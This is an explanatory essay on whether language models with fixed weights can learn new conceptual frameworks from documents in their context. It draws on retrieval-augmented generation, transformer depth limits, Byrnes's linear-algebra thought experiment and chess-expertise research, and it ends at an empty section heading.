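# Can Retrieval Replace Conceptual Understanding in Automated Research?

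## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its output depends on the text its developers trained it on and the text someone gives it while it runs. People now use these models for scientific research, where the most important documents are often newer than the training text, so their usefulness there depends heavily on how much they can do using only the documents they are given.

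Can a language model that no longer changes do frontier research in a field whose concepts were absent from its training, if it has the field's documents? For some tasks, documents are plainly enough. If a chemist asks a model for the melting point of a compound that her laboratory first made last month, the training text cannot contain the answer, but a search tool can find the lab report and the model can copy out the number. Now suppose a model's training text contained no quantum mechanics. Someone gives it the papers of 1925 and 1926 in which Heisenberg, Born, Schrödinger and others founded the theory, and asks it for the next result. No search is needed because the model already has the right papers, but it is much less clear whether it could use them.

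### Weights, context and in-context learning

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine which output follows from which input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a model processes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The software turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can encode possible meanings, and a stack of layers then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.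 To write a sentence, the program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

During training, software compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next in the text, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have scored higher. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training, on instructions and human ratings for example, change the same weights further. After training ends, the weights stay fixed. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) stresses that a model in use does not keep learning from its users, even if the product around it gives that impression. Lin distinguishes parametric memory (the weights), contextual memory (the text the model is processing) and external memory (files, databases, saved logs). Material in external memory affects an answer only once software copies it into the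 context or developers train a later model on it.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its own output. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, compares it to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's newer models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The founding papers of quantum mechanics would fit easily. But accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so a model may still have trouble using a text that fits.

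In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from material in the context window alone. For example, a model shown a few invented words with their invented plurals will often form the next plural correctly. *Nested Learning* (2025) recounts the original definition, given by Brown and colleagues in 2020, in which a model uses what it acquired in training to infer and perform a new task from a few examples or an instruction. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) define it much more broadly. They argue that any text whose earlier part makes the later part easier to predict elicits a kind of in-context learning. Copying a melting point out of a lab report would then count, so we can conclude little about how far such learning goes from the fact that models learn in context.

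The line between context and weights is also less sharp than the vocabulary suggests. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the basic building block of these models, an attention layer (which mixes information between tokens) followed by a small conventional network. Write W for the weights of that network, C for the context and x for the query. They showed that

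output(C, x; W) = output(x; W + ΔW(C))

With the context, the block gives the same output as it would without the context if its weights were slightly different. The change in weights, ΔW, has low rank, meaning it consists of only a few patterns of adjustment, and it lasts only as long as the context does. A textbook in the context window therefore acts somewhat like a lesson. The equation doesn't show whether such a limited change can have the same effect as training, which adjusts the weights repeatedly, with each adjustment building on the last.

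Writers agree least about the term continual learning. Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and counts written notes and retrieval as possible ways to do this. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, uses the term only for lasting changes to the weights that add "knowledge, not just information". An assistant that writes down a user's preference and later finds the note in its context is learning continually by Lampinen's definition but not by Byrnes's.

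### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval finds stored text and places it in the context window without changing the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many variants, and *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) briefly describes the standard one. Suppose the chemist's laboratory keeps 2,000 reports and its new compound is called K-17.

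1. Software splits the reports into short passages. One of them reads: "After drying, K-17 melted at 141 °C." (Engineers call these passages chunks, a word that psychologists use for something else.)
2. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores all the vectors in an index.
3. The chemist asks when K-17 turns liquid. The same model turns her question into a vector, and the index returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to it, perhaps the best five. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.
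4. The software inserts those five passages into the context window next to the question.
5. The language model generates an answer from the question and the passages together: 141 °C.

Each step can fail in its own way. Cutting the text in the wrong place may leave the temperature in one passage and the compound's name in the next. Vector matching handles paraphrase well ("turns liquid" against "melted"), but older methods that match exact words are often safer for rare names like K-17. Tang and colleagues describe combining the two as a robust default. In newer systems, the language model also decides whether to search, writes the query, and searches again if the results are poor, so one bad query no longer ruins the answer.

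Search is still harder in an unfamiliar field. One technique in Tang and colleagues' review has the model write a hypothetical answer and then look for passages that resemble it, assuming that documents look more like answers than like questions. A model with no quantum mechanics in its weights would have to base that answer on classical physics, and would probably retrieve the wrong passages.

### Understanding, defined by ability

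Understanding has no agreed definition, but a definition by ability is enough for judging automated research. A system has conceptual understanding of a text if it can answer questions that the text does not answer, find faults in it, and build on it. Byrnes proposes a similar test for a model with the textbook of a new science in its context window.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, formalized a definition of this type. They start from a set of questions, a probability that each question comes up, and a score between 0 and 1 for every possible answer. A system understands the domain if its average score reaches a pass mark, for example 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, stays below a tiny threshold such as 0.001. "I don't know" can score well when the question is open. Nobody can ask every question in a large domain, so they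 rely on random samples. They show that explanations reduce the number of questions a tester needs, because a good explanation implies the answers to many similar questions.

With this definition alone, a decent search engine would pass whenever the text contained all the answers, so the test also needs questions that the text doesn't answer.

Defining understanding by ability leaves aside whether the system has any inner comprehension. Some researchers examine its internal structure instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ties conceptual understanding to "features", directions in a model's internal space that connect the many appearances of a single thing or property. Keller and Eisenmann, drawing on a framework by Chen and colleagues, point out that a machine may meet an ability-based definition but not one that requires satisfactory internal models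 of the world. A laboratory that wants a new result can accept such a machine, but inner structure may be useful evidence, since a system that passes a test by recalling similar questions could fail on the next real problem.

### New facts, new rules and new frameworks

Documents vary widely in how new they are to a model. For example, the melting point of the compound K-17 is new to the model, but the model learned in training what "compound", "melting" and "degree Celsius" mean, so it lacks only the number.

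A new rule requires more, but it can be stated using known concepts. In 1910 the physicist Frederick Lindemann proposed that a crystal melts once its atoms vibrate across a certain fraction of the distance to their neighbours. A reader who knew about atoms, vibration and distance but had never heard of the rule could understand it from that sentence alone and apply it to crystals the sentence does not mention.

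A new framework is a set of concepts that a learner has to learn in relation to one another. Byrnes's example is linear algebra, with its matrices, bases, ranks and eigenvectors. A typical textbook sentence connects one of these concepts to another, so a reader who knows none of them sees one unknown word explained by another. Retrieval can fetch the definition of every word in the sentence and still leave that reader understanding little more than before. Byrnes concludes that this kind of understanding has to be in the model's weights.

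The degrees have no sharp boundaries, and they describe how new a text is to a particular reader. Lindemann's rule would belong to a new framework for someone who had no idea of an atom. Judging how new a document is to a model therefore requires knowing what the model's training text contained, and outsiders rarely know that exactly for the largest commercial models.

### Finding, using and inventing

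People who argue about whether retrieval is enough often conflate three questions: whether a system can find the right text, whether it can use that text, and whether it can invent concepts that no text contains. Ordinary test scores do not separate the first two. Tang and colleagues note that a test that checks only final answers cannot show whether the system failed to find the evidence or found it and ignored it.

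*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the two. Doctoral students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025, and 14 models answered each question under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model received | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 55.9 | 65.8 |
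| The question and a list of the concepts it needs | 75.4 | 83.8 |
| The question and the relevant papers | 62.9 | 71.4 |
| The question, the relevant papers and distracting ones | 51.2 | 71.1 |

The models scored 12.5 points lower with only relevant papers in the context window than with the concepts spelled out, even though the papers left them no searching to do. With the concepts listed, they still missed a quarter of the questions. They often named the right concept but failed to carry it out as a procedure and used a more familiar method instead. GPT-5.2's results suggest that the different weaknesses may shrink at different speeds. Distracting papers barely lowered its score, while they had lowered GPT-5.1's by about ten points. But the gap between scores with the concepts and scores with only relevant papers narrowed only from 14.5 points to 12.4.

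Two features of the test limit what one can infer from it. The software shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle, so part of the loss may come from text that the models never received. The models also got more than half the questions right with no help, even though Ying and colleagues had kept only questions that a screening model failed three times in a row, so many of the concepts were evidently not new to the models tested. The results distinguish quite well between finding information and using it, but they provide little evidence about a framework that is wholly missing from the weights.

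Inventing a concept is different from learning to use one, as Schrödinger's readers did in 1926. Schrödinger had to arrive at his concepts without a document that contained them. Most scientists spend their careers working within frameworks that other people made, so a system that could pick up a new framework but never create one would still be very valuable. A model with fixed weights that invented a concept would also need to be able to use new concepts from text, because it could keep its invention only as a written note and would later have to use that note like any other unfamiliar text.

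Forecasts of automated research depend partly on these answers. If documents are enough even for a new framework, a model with fixed weights can keep up with a changing field as long as its context window is large enough. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* optimistically estimates that about 40 million tokens, forty times the limit Anthropic gives, might hold several months of work experience. If documents are not enough, work beyond the concepts a model was trained on has to wait for new weights. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) think that context alone is not enough, and propose periodically updating a system's weights with its stored memories. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons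 to expect another decade of work on AI agents. Lampinen is less sure that any particular goal requires continual learning, because a model may learn a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician does and still produce new insights there. Forecasters therefore also need to know how much research requires a new framework.

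## A model without linear algebra, given the textbook

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a thought experiment about giving a model a framework that is entirely new to it. A developer deletes linear algebra from a large language model's training text, along with everything people have derived from it, including quantum mechanics, computer graphics, much of statistics and the mathematics of neural networks. The developer trains a model on the rest and fixes its weights, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks it to extend the subject.

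Byrnes predicts that the model would fail even with the textbook. He wrote that language models "would crash and burn" if the context window held many interrelated concepts that the training text lacked. He thinks a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if its training text used nearly all of them properly many times.

The experiment would be expensive because it would require filtering a whole training corpus and doing a full training run. Models trained only on old texts are a partial test. For now, the prediction rests mostly on arguments about knowledge and about transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

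### Knowledge and information

Byrnes uses "information" to mean what a person or a program can look up, and "knowledge" to mean a web of connected facts together with ways of thinking about them. His example is Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who receives a database of a thousand textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog finds a rule in a laser safety manual that limits the reflected energy of short pulses. He doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is, and each answer he looks up raises more questions. He would need years of study before the database was useful to him, and Byrnes counts that study as a change to the "weights" in Grog's brain.

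One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that textbooks usually explain how things connect rather than just list facts, so knowledge can exist in writing too. Another agreed that Grog fails with a database, but wondered how Grog would do with an impractically large working memory and after being walked through all thousand books in order. This commenter had noticed a sharp drop in quality when Anthropic's model Claude began searching books instead of receiving them whole in its context window.

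That is only one user's impression, but the objection seems right. Grog's failure shows that search is not enough for someone who lacks the concepts, but it leaves open whether reading the whole textbook could supply them. Byrnes needs a further argument about what happens inside the model.

### From matrix to eigenvector

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a vector, one multiplies the entries of each row by the matching entries of the vector and adds up the results for that row. If the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 3) and the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 1). To multiply two matrices, one does the same with each column of the second.

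An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only rescales. The vector (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix above, and its scale factor, the eigenvalue, is 3. The vector (1, 0) is not an eigenvector, because the matrix sends it to (2, 1), which points in a different direction. A student who understands this can see, without doing the multiplications, that multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix ten times rescales it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

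A reader can't understand the definition of an eigenvector without knowing how to multiply by a matrix, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. Concepts in later chapters depend on longer chains of prerequisites, and some of these chains form loops. For instance, students learn what matrices are for by studying linear maps, and they learn about linear maps largely by working with matrices.

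In a model trained on linear algebra, the early layers can turn the token "eigenvector" into a vector that encodes much of the concept, which leaves the other layers free to work on the question. In Byrnes's model, the early layers have only an unfamiliar string, so the model must use some of its layers to assemble the concept from the text in its context window. The pass then produces one new token, and the next pass starts from the same weights.

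In practice, the software stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in a key-value cache, and later tokens draw on these instead of having them recomputed. A fresh pass over the same text would give the same results. Since each token can draw only on earlier ones, nothing the model writes after page 400 changes how it represented page 3.

A long chain of definitions need not exhaust a large model's layers. If each link used one layer, a model with 100 layers could follow at most 100 links, but *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, a post on a personal website, describes a shortcut. In the first layer, information about each term is combined with information about the term it refers to. In the second, each term draws on one that has already been combined with its own reference, and so reaches twice as far back. The reach doubles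 with each layer, so n layers can resolve on the order of 2ⁿ links, and about ten would be enough for a chain of a thousand. The post shows what is possible but is weak evidence about real models, and following a reference is easier than combining two ideas into a third.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Another commenter made the depth argument more precise, saying that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D steps of gradient descent in one pass, no matter how long its context window is. Gradient descent reduces a model's error in training through a series of small weight changes, each building on the last. Byrnes has in mind learning that takes millions of steps, far more than a hundred layers could carry out.

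The idea of one step per layer goes back to work that Byrnes cites himself. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, considered a very simple learning problem, with N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a rule y = Wx to find. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The prediction for a new input x therefore changes by

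ΔW x = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

This is a sum over the examples, with each error weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer computes the same kind of sum over the tokens in its context. With suitable weights, one layer therefore performs one step of gradient descent, and K layers can perform K steps. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on such problems, it behaved almost exactly like their construction. Models with several layers learned to do better than plain gradient descent.

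So D layers are enough for D steps on this problem. There is little evidence for the commenter's converse claim, that D layers allow no more than D steps. Huang, Wang and Lee proved it for one case, showing that a transformer with one simplified layer and no written reasoning can implement only a single step.

With more layers, the claim fails if a step is measured by how much it reduces the error. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that successive layers of a trained model closely matched Newton's method, which is faster than gradient descent, at about three iterations per middle layer. If the remaining error is one half and gradient descent halves it at each step, it needs seven more steps to reach 1/256. Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step, so it needs three (1/4, 1/16,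 1/256). Some single layers in the trained model made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

Neither result carries over easily to a textbook. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that von Oswald and colleagues studied small models on toy regression problems rather than large language models. Linear regression is also unusually easy to speed up because an exact formula gives the answer, and nobody has a formula for learning a subject from a book. Imitating the training of a deep network seems to take more layers. One known construction uses 2N + 4 layers for each step of gradient descent on an N-layer network, so a 120-layer transformer could perform five steps on a ten-layer network, though a more efficient construction may exist.

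The same commenter also appealed to circuit theory, placing a transformer's forward pass in TC0, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarizes the proofs that, depending on the assumptions, the depth of a pass either stays constant as the text gets longer or grows with the logarithm of its length.

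They also calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, given a text of T tokens, the longest chain of consecutive operations is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text raises this limit by only 20 operations, so a second textbook gives the model more material but hardly any more consecutive steps in which to process it.

These theorems don't show that the model would fail at linear algebra. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out success by a particular model with a particular book. Also, the claim that computers can efficiently solve some problems that shallow circuits cannot rests on conjectures, though widely believed ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give one example of such a problem, planning in a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, but they give no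 such result for understanding a text.

### Written reasoning and stored activations

The depth limit applies to a single pass, but current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer a hard question. In a standard transformer, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, and they can return to the first layer only through the tokens the model writes. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens has gone through 600,000 layers in sequence. In an exchange with Byrnes, one commenter thought that retrieval together with written reasoning already mostly solves the problem.

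Byrnes replies that his argument stays the same if one replaces a single forward pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning. He may be right, but then his argument cannot depend on the number of layers. A better reason for doubt is that each token carries so little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while the model's internal vectors contain thousands of numbers. Later layers may have worked out something useful about eigenvectors, but on the next pass the early layers receive only the words. This limit is specific to the standard design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) mentions "full-bandwidth transformers", which can carry their internal state forward through a whole context window.

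Other replies point to the stored activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. The equation by Dherin and colleagues shows that a context can have the same effect on a block as a small change to its weights. The store can also be very large. A model with 60 layers that keeps 2,000 numbers per layer for each token would store 120 billion numbers over a million tokens, more than many models have weights. One commenter saw no evidence that learning in activations is inherently less expressive than learning in weights. Byrnes grants that a network with a large enough internal state could in principle imitate the changing weights of another learner, but he doubts that any training process would find such a solution or that it would be practical to run.

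Stored activations can hold what a text contains. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to replace the key-value cache of a long text with a smaller one. The method trains the smaller cache by gradient descent, adjusting the stored numbers as if they were weights. The result therefore supports the claim about capacity but is little evidence of what a model gains from simply processing the text.

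The representations that models form without such training seem less durable. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found vectors that can transfer a newly learned task to another copy of a model without the full prompt. The vectors condensed evidence from several examples, but they appeared only sporadically across the context.

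Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use what they have encoded. They placed everyday words on a hidden map, such as a four-by-four grid, and gave the models a long random walk over it, so each word in the text was followed by one of its neighbours on the map. The models' internal vectors gradually took on the shape of the map. The models then saw a few examples of a rule, such as "move two cells down", and had to apply it to a new word. They mostly could not use the map to do this. Openly available models with up to 27 billion weights got about 40% right on the small grid and generally did worse on larger ones.

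GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing, did better when the map was a line, but their performance dropped sharply when it was a grid. Removing the written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash better. Newer models may well score higher. The standard design has its bottleneck in the earlier layers, and Lepori and colleagues suspect that making the new meanings available there would help.

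A control test is more informative about the textbook case. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates outright, both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. A textbook also states things outright, so this result counts in favour of the model that has one. But the Gemini models had learned about coordinates in training, so the control shows only that they could use new facts in familiar terms, whereas Byrnes's model would have to learn the terms as well.

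### Notes written for the model itself

Developers could try to train this ability directly. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so a developer could reward a model for writing explanations that help it answer later questions. Textbook authors write for people, but a model trained this way might learn to fill its context window with examples and comparisons that work for a reader like itself. A commenter added that as training tasks get longer, models face more pressure to learn within a single attempt.

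*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models can learn to use definitions, and that the right kind of practice matters. Its prompts assign made-up endings to "small", "big", "one" and "many", show three of the four combinations on invented words, and ask for the fourth. If "big" is -or and "many" is -nak, then "big many wug" is wug-or-nak. A model that copies the closest example writes wug-or-um, using the ending for "one". Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right answer, six the copied one, and three fell in between.

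They then trained a small model on a billion extra tokens, including real passages that define a term and later use it, but this did not help. Training on artificial documents that define word endings and then require the model to supply them did help. Exercises built from real documents taught models to follow newly assigned labels but did not change their performance on the word endings. These results come from small models and a toy task. If the same holds for large models, a developer could teach the use of definitions, but the model would need very varied practice before the skill carried over to a whole new science.

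Byrnes answers that such notes are only more textbook. He sees no reason why a model that cannot get a framework from 800 pages by good authors would get it from another 800 pages in the same context window.

Notes can do more than this suggests, because they can record results the model has worked out since it began, which a textbook doesn't contain. After 10,000 tokens of calculation, a model can write down that ten multiplications rescale (1, 1) by 59,049, and every later pass can start from that line. Notes can also explain new concepts in terms of ones already in the weights. For a reader who knows only about rubber sheets, "a direction that the stretching leaves alone" is a decent first account of an eigenvector.

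Byrnes could respond that such translations eventually stop working. The rubber sheet doesn't help with a matrix that has no real eigenvectors, such as one that rotates the plane by 90 degrees. The model would then need a new comparison or have to return to the definitions. How far a model could get with such notes is an empirical question, and it would depend on how much the new subject overlaps with what the model has already learned.

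### Impossible or only slow

Linear algebra reduces to arithmetic. You can replace "eigenvector" with its definition, then replace the terms in that definition, and continue until only numbers, sums and products are left, all of which would have been in the training data of Byrnes's model. But the full expansion can be very long. If every definition uses two concepts from the level below, a concept ten levels up expands into 1,024 basic terms. Mathematicians avoid this by learning to treat an eigenvector as a single thing. A model without that ability could still reach correct results, but its reasoning would be longer and have more places for mistakes.

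In principle, a model with fixed weights, unlimited notes and no errors could carry out gradient descent in writing. It would write down the weights of a second network, calculate each adjustment to them, and use the resulting network to answer questions. This would be extremely slow, but it means the limited depth of a single pass can't make the task impossible for a model that writes. A model with access to a computer could train the second network directly, but the thought experiment forbids that, and Byrnes would count it as real learning because weights change.

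Byrnes's wording fits this reading, since he says that the only *practical* way to find out what millions of steps of a learning algorithm produce is to run them. His argument therefore depends on how much extra computing the alternative would need, which nobody has worked out. A well-funded laboratory could live with a tenfold increase for work in a new field, but a millionfold increase would settle the matter in Byrnes's favour.

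### Using a framework and inventing one

Byrnes extends the argument to future AI, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing the datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. Over a single minute, the models might keep up, because people cannot build and absorb many new concepts in a minute either.

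Models that fail the textbook test would also fail to invent a framework of their own, since they could keep new concepts only as notes. Passing the test might not be enough, though, because a model would also have to notice that the old concepts were failing and try out new ones, with no textbook author to tell it which were worth keeping.

On invention, Byrnes argues that a model trained to imitate a learner acquires the learner's abilities but not its way of learning. A commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered a counterexample, a game-playing model trained on another program's learning history. When Byrnes asked whether the model had ever outperformed the best play in its training data, glazgogabgolab admitted misreading the graph that seemed to show it had. Another commenter had built a small recurrent network that imitated a simple trial-and-error method for choosing between options. It was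 trained on 50 steps but kept learning up to step 100. This shows that a network can keep learning with fixed weights, but the method it imitated is tiny compared with a science.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a more direct test of concept learning, in which small language models had to generalize to the number zero after training that left it out. Models first trained on ordinary language learned faster, possibly because they could draw on a related idea such as "nothing". If so, the distance between a new concept and the old ones matters a great deal, and a model without linear algebra and everything derived from it starts unusually far away. Much real research starts closer, and AI research in particular may need few new concepts. Real laboratories are also open to the outside, so people there can write up a discovery and train the next model on it.

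## Chess masters and the patterns they store

Byrnes contrasts knowledge with information that a person can look up. Research on chess makes this contrast less clear, because much of a master's knowledge seems to consist of a very large number of patterns that the master looks up in memory. Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1890s, and Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, compare the game's role in their field to that of the fruit fly in biology. Chess is convenient to study partly because players have Elo ratings, which measure their strength from their results. Masters are rated about 2200 to 2400, and grandmasters are usually above 2500.

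### Five seconds at the board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as the others, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. The difference was much larger in a memory test, in which players saw a position from a grandmaster game for five seconds or less and then tried to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically got 23 or 24 of 25 pieces right, while weaker players did far worse. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes later criticism of de Groot's small sample and statistics, but other researchers have repeatedly found the same difference in memory.

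In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. The master did worse than de Groot's players, probably because several of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, the three scored 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognized four of these nine but scored only slightly higher on them than on the others (83% against 79%), so memory for particular games can't explain the result.

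Chase and Simon also tested the players on boards with randomly placed pieces. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Masters evidently don't have better memories in general. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), a review of a book by Hearst and Knott, reports that even masters who can play many games at once without seeing a board have ordinary memories outside chess.

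Three players are too few to show that stronger players lose their whole advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random boards, and the strongest group outscored the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand times. But the advantage is small. An extra 400 Elo points goes with recalling about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a board from a real game. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts in other fields also have a moderate advantage in recalling random material from their field.

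Masters' small advantage on random boards helps explain their large advantage on real game positions. A random board has no overall meaning, so theories that masters remember a position by grasping its overall meaning don't easily explain the small advantage. If masters know many thousands of small patterns, a few will appear on a random board by chance. *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* proposes that masters may also look for patterns more actively when a board seems strange.

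### Chunks and templates

In psychology, a chunk is a familiar pattern that a person stores and recognizes as one unit. Chase and Simon reasoned that short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must store about four in each. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they had the same players copy positions that stayed in view. The players rarely paused more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated longer pauses in the memory test as boundaries between chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand next to each other and share a colour. These relations were not much more common than chance across a boundary. On this account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the contents in long-term memory.

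The usual estimate is that a master holds about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. This estimate comes from a program by Simon and Gilmartin that learned patterns and used them to rebuild positions. They extrapolated from the program's scores to a master's and got a range of 10,000 to 100,000, according to *Expert Chess Memory*. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the number could be less than half as large if one chunk covered the same pattern in either colour and anywhere on the board.

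*Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, a second paper by Gobet and Simon from 1996, tested this objection with mirror images. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence but moves the pieces to less familiar squares. If chunks recorded only the relations between pieces, the swap should not affect recall. But masters placed 63% of the pieces correctly on boards with left and right swapped, against 77% on boards without the swap. Over all players the loss was 10.3 percentage points, close to the 11.4 points lost by a program whose patterns recorded exact squares. Chunks therefore seem to include location, which weakens the case for Holding's lower estimate, although the experiment gives only rough support for the size of the old figure. The program's recall also grew with the logarithm of the number of patterns it had learned, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 patterns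 helped it about as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) checked how long players in 76,562 games kept to known sequences of opening moves. They concluded that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves.

The original chunking theory held that masters keep their chunk labels in short-term memory, where a distracting task should erase them. According to *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, however, distraction hardly affects masters' recall, and they can remember several boards shown one after another. Masters also use larger chunks than the theory assumed. In the mirror-image experiment, their largest chunk per board averaged ten pieces.

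Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. When a master sees a position from the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, a well-known opening line, a few chunks bring the template to mind. The master then corrects whatever differs from the standard position and fills in the slots. Gobet and Simon think a template takes perhaps hours to learn and that masters have several thousand. Three thousand templates at three hours each would take 9,000 hours, which is compatible with Simon and Chase's older estimate that high-level expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice.

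### Recognition as a kind of retrieval

Simon held that an expert's intuition is recognition. Something familiar in the situation gives the expert access to stored information, including what to do next. When masters say they "see" the right move, Chase and Simon therefore took them literally. Gobet and Simon compare expert memory to an "indexed data base", which is close to how an engineer would describe a retrieval system. If they are right, retrieval and understanding are compatible. A master relies heavily on very fast lookup but can still answer questions about a position that no book covers, and so meets the ability-based definition of understanding.

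This lookup differs from using a library because a master's chunk comes with its meaning and often with a plan, such as an attack on the king, while a library's reader still has to interpret the text. Masters also index their chunks by features that matter in play, much as physicists sort problems by categories that beginners don't have. For example, a white knight on c3 behind pawns on c4 and d4 controls eight squares. If the whole group is two squares further left, the knight controls only four, so it makes sense that the two patterns have separate entries. Masters built this index over years of play and study, and they can't pass it on to a beginner by lending out their books.

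A beginner with an encyclopedia of all 50,000 patterns would need 28 hours to look through it once, at two seconds per pattern. A computer could search it instantly, but only for features that someone specified, and a beginner wouldn't know which to specify. A language model that is new to a field may have the same problem when searching the field's papers.

The analogy is weaker on capacity. People need chunks partly because they can keep only a few things in mind, while a model with a million-token context window can hold a chessboard, or a textbook, without grouping the contents into chunks. So the recall experiments alone don't show that a model needs anything like chunks. The better argument is that chunks direct a master's attention to the few moves worth considering, which a larger context window doesn't do.

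### Outside their own openings

A master's store of patterns also has gaps. Chess players specialize in particular openings, which lead to different kinds of positions, so researchers can find players of equal strength who know different parts of the game. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave such players positions from inside and outside their specialities. Within their specialities, the players remembered positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. An average player who improved that much would overtake about a third of all players.

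The players also approached problems differently outside their speciality. *No level up!* describes similar results in medicine, political science and experimental design, where experts outside their own area fall back on general methods and lose some of their advantage. They keep some of it, which is encouraging for a model that knows a neighbouring field.

Familiar patterns can also keep players from finding the best solution. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić and colleagues describe problems that have a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Experts often missed the better solution because of the familiar one, and their performance fell to that of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest experts were the least affected. In such cases, players need something besides recognition to reject the tempting familiar move.

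### What calculation adds

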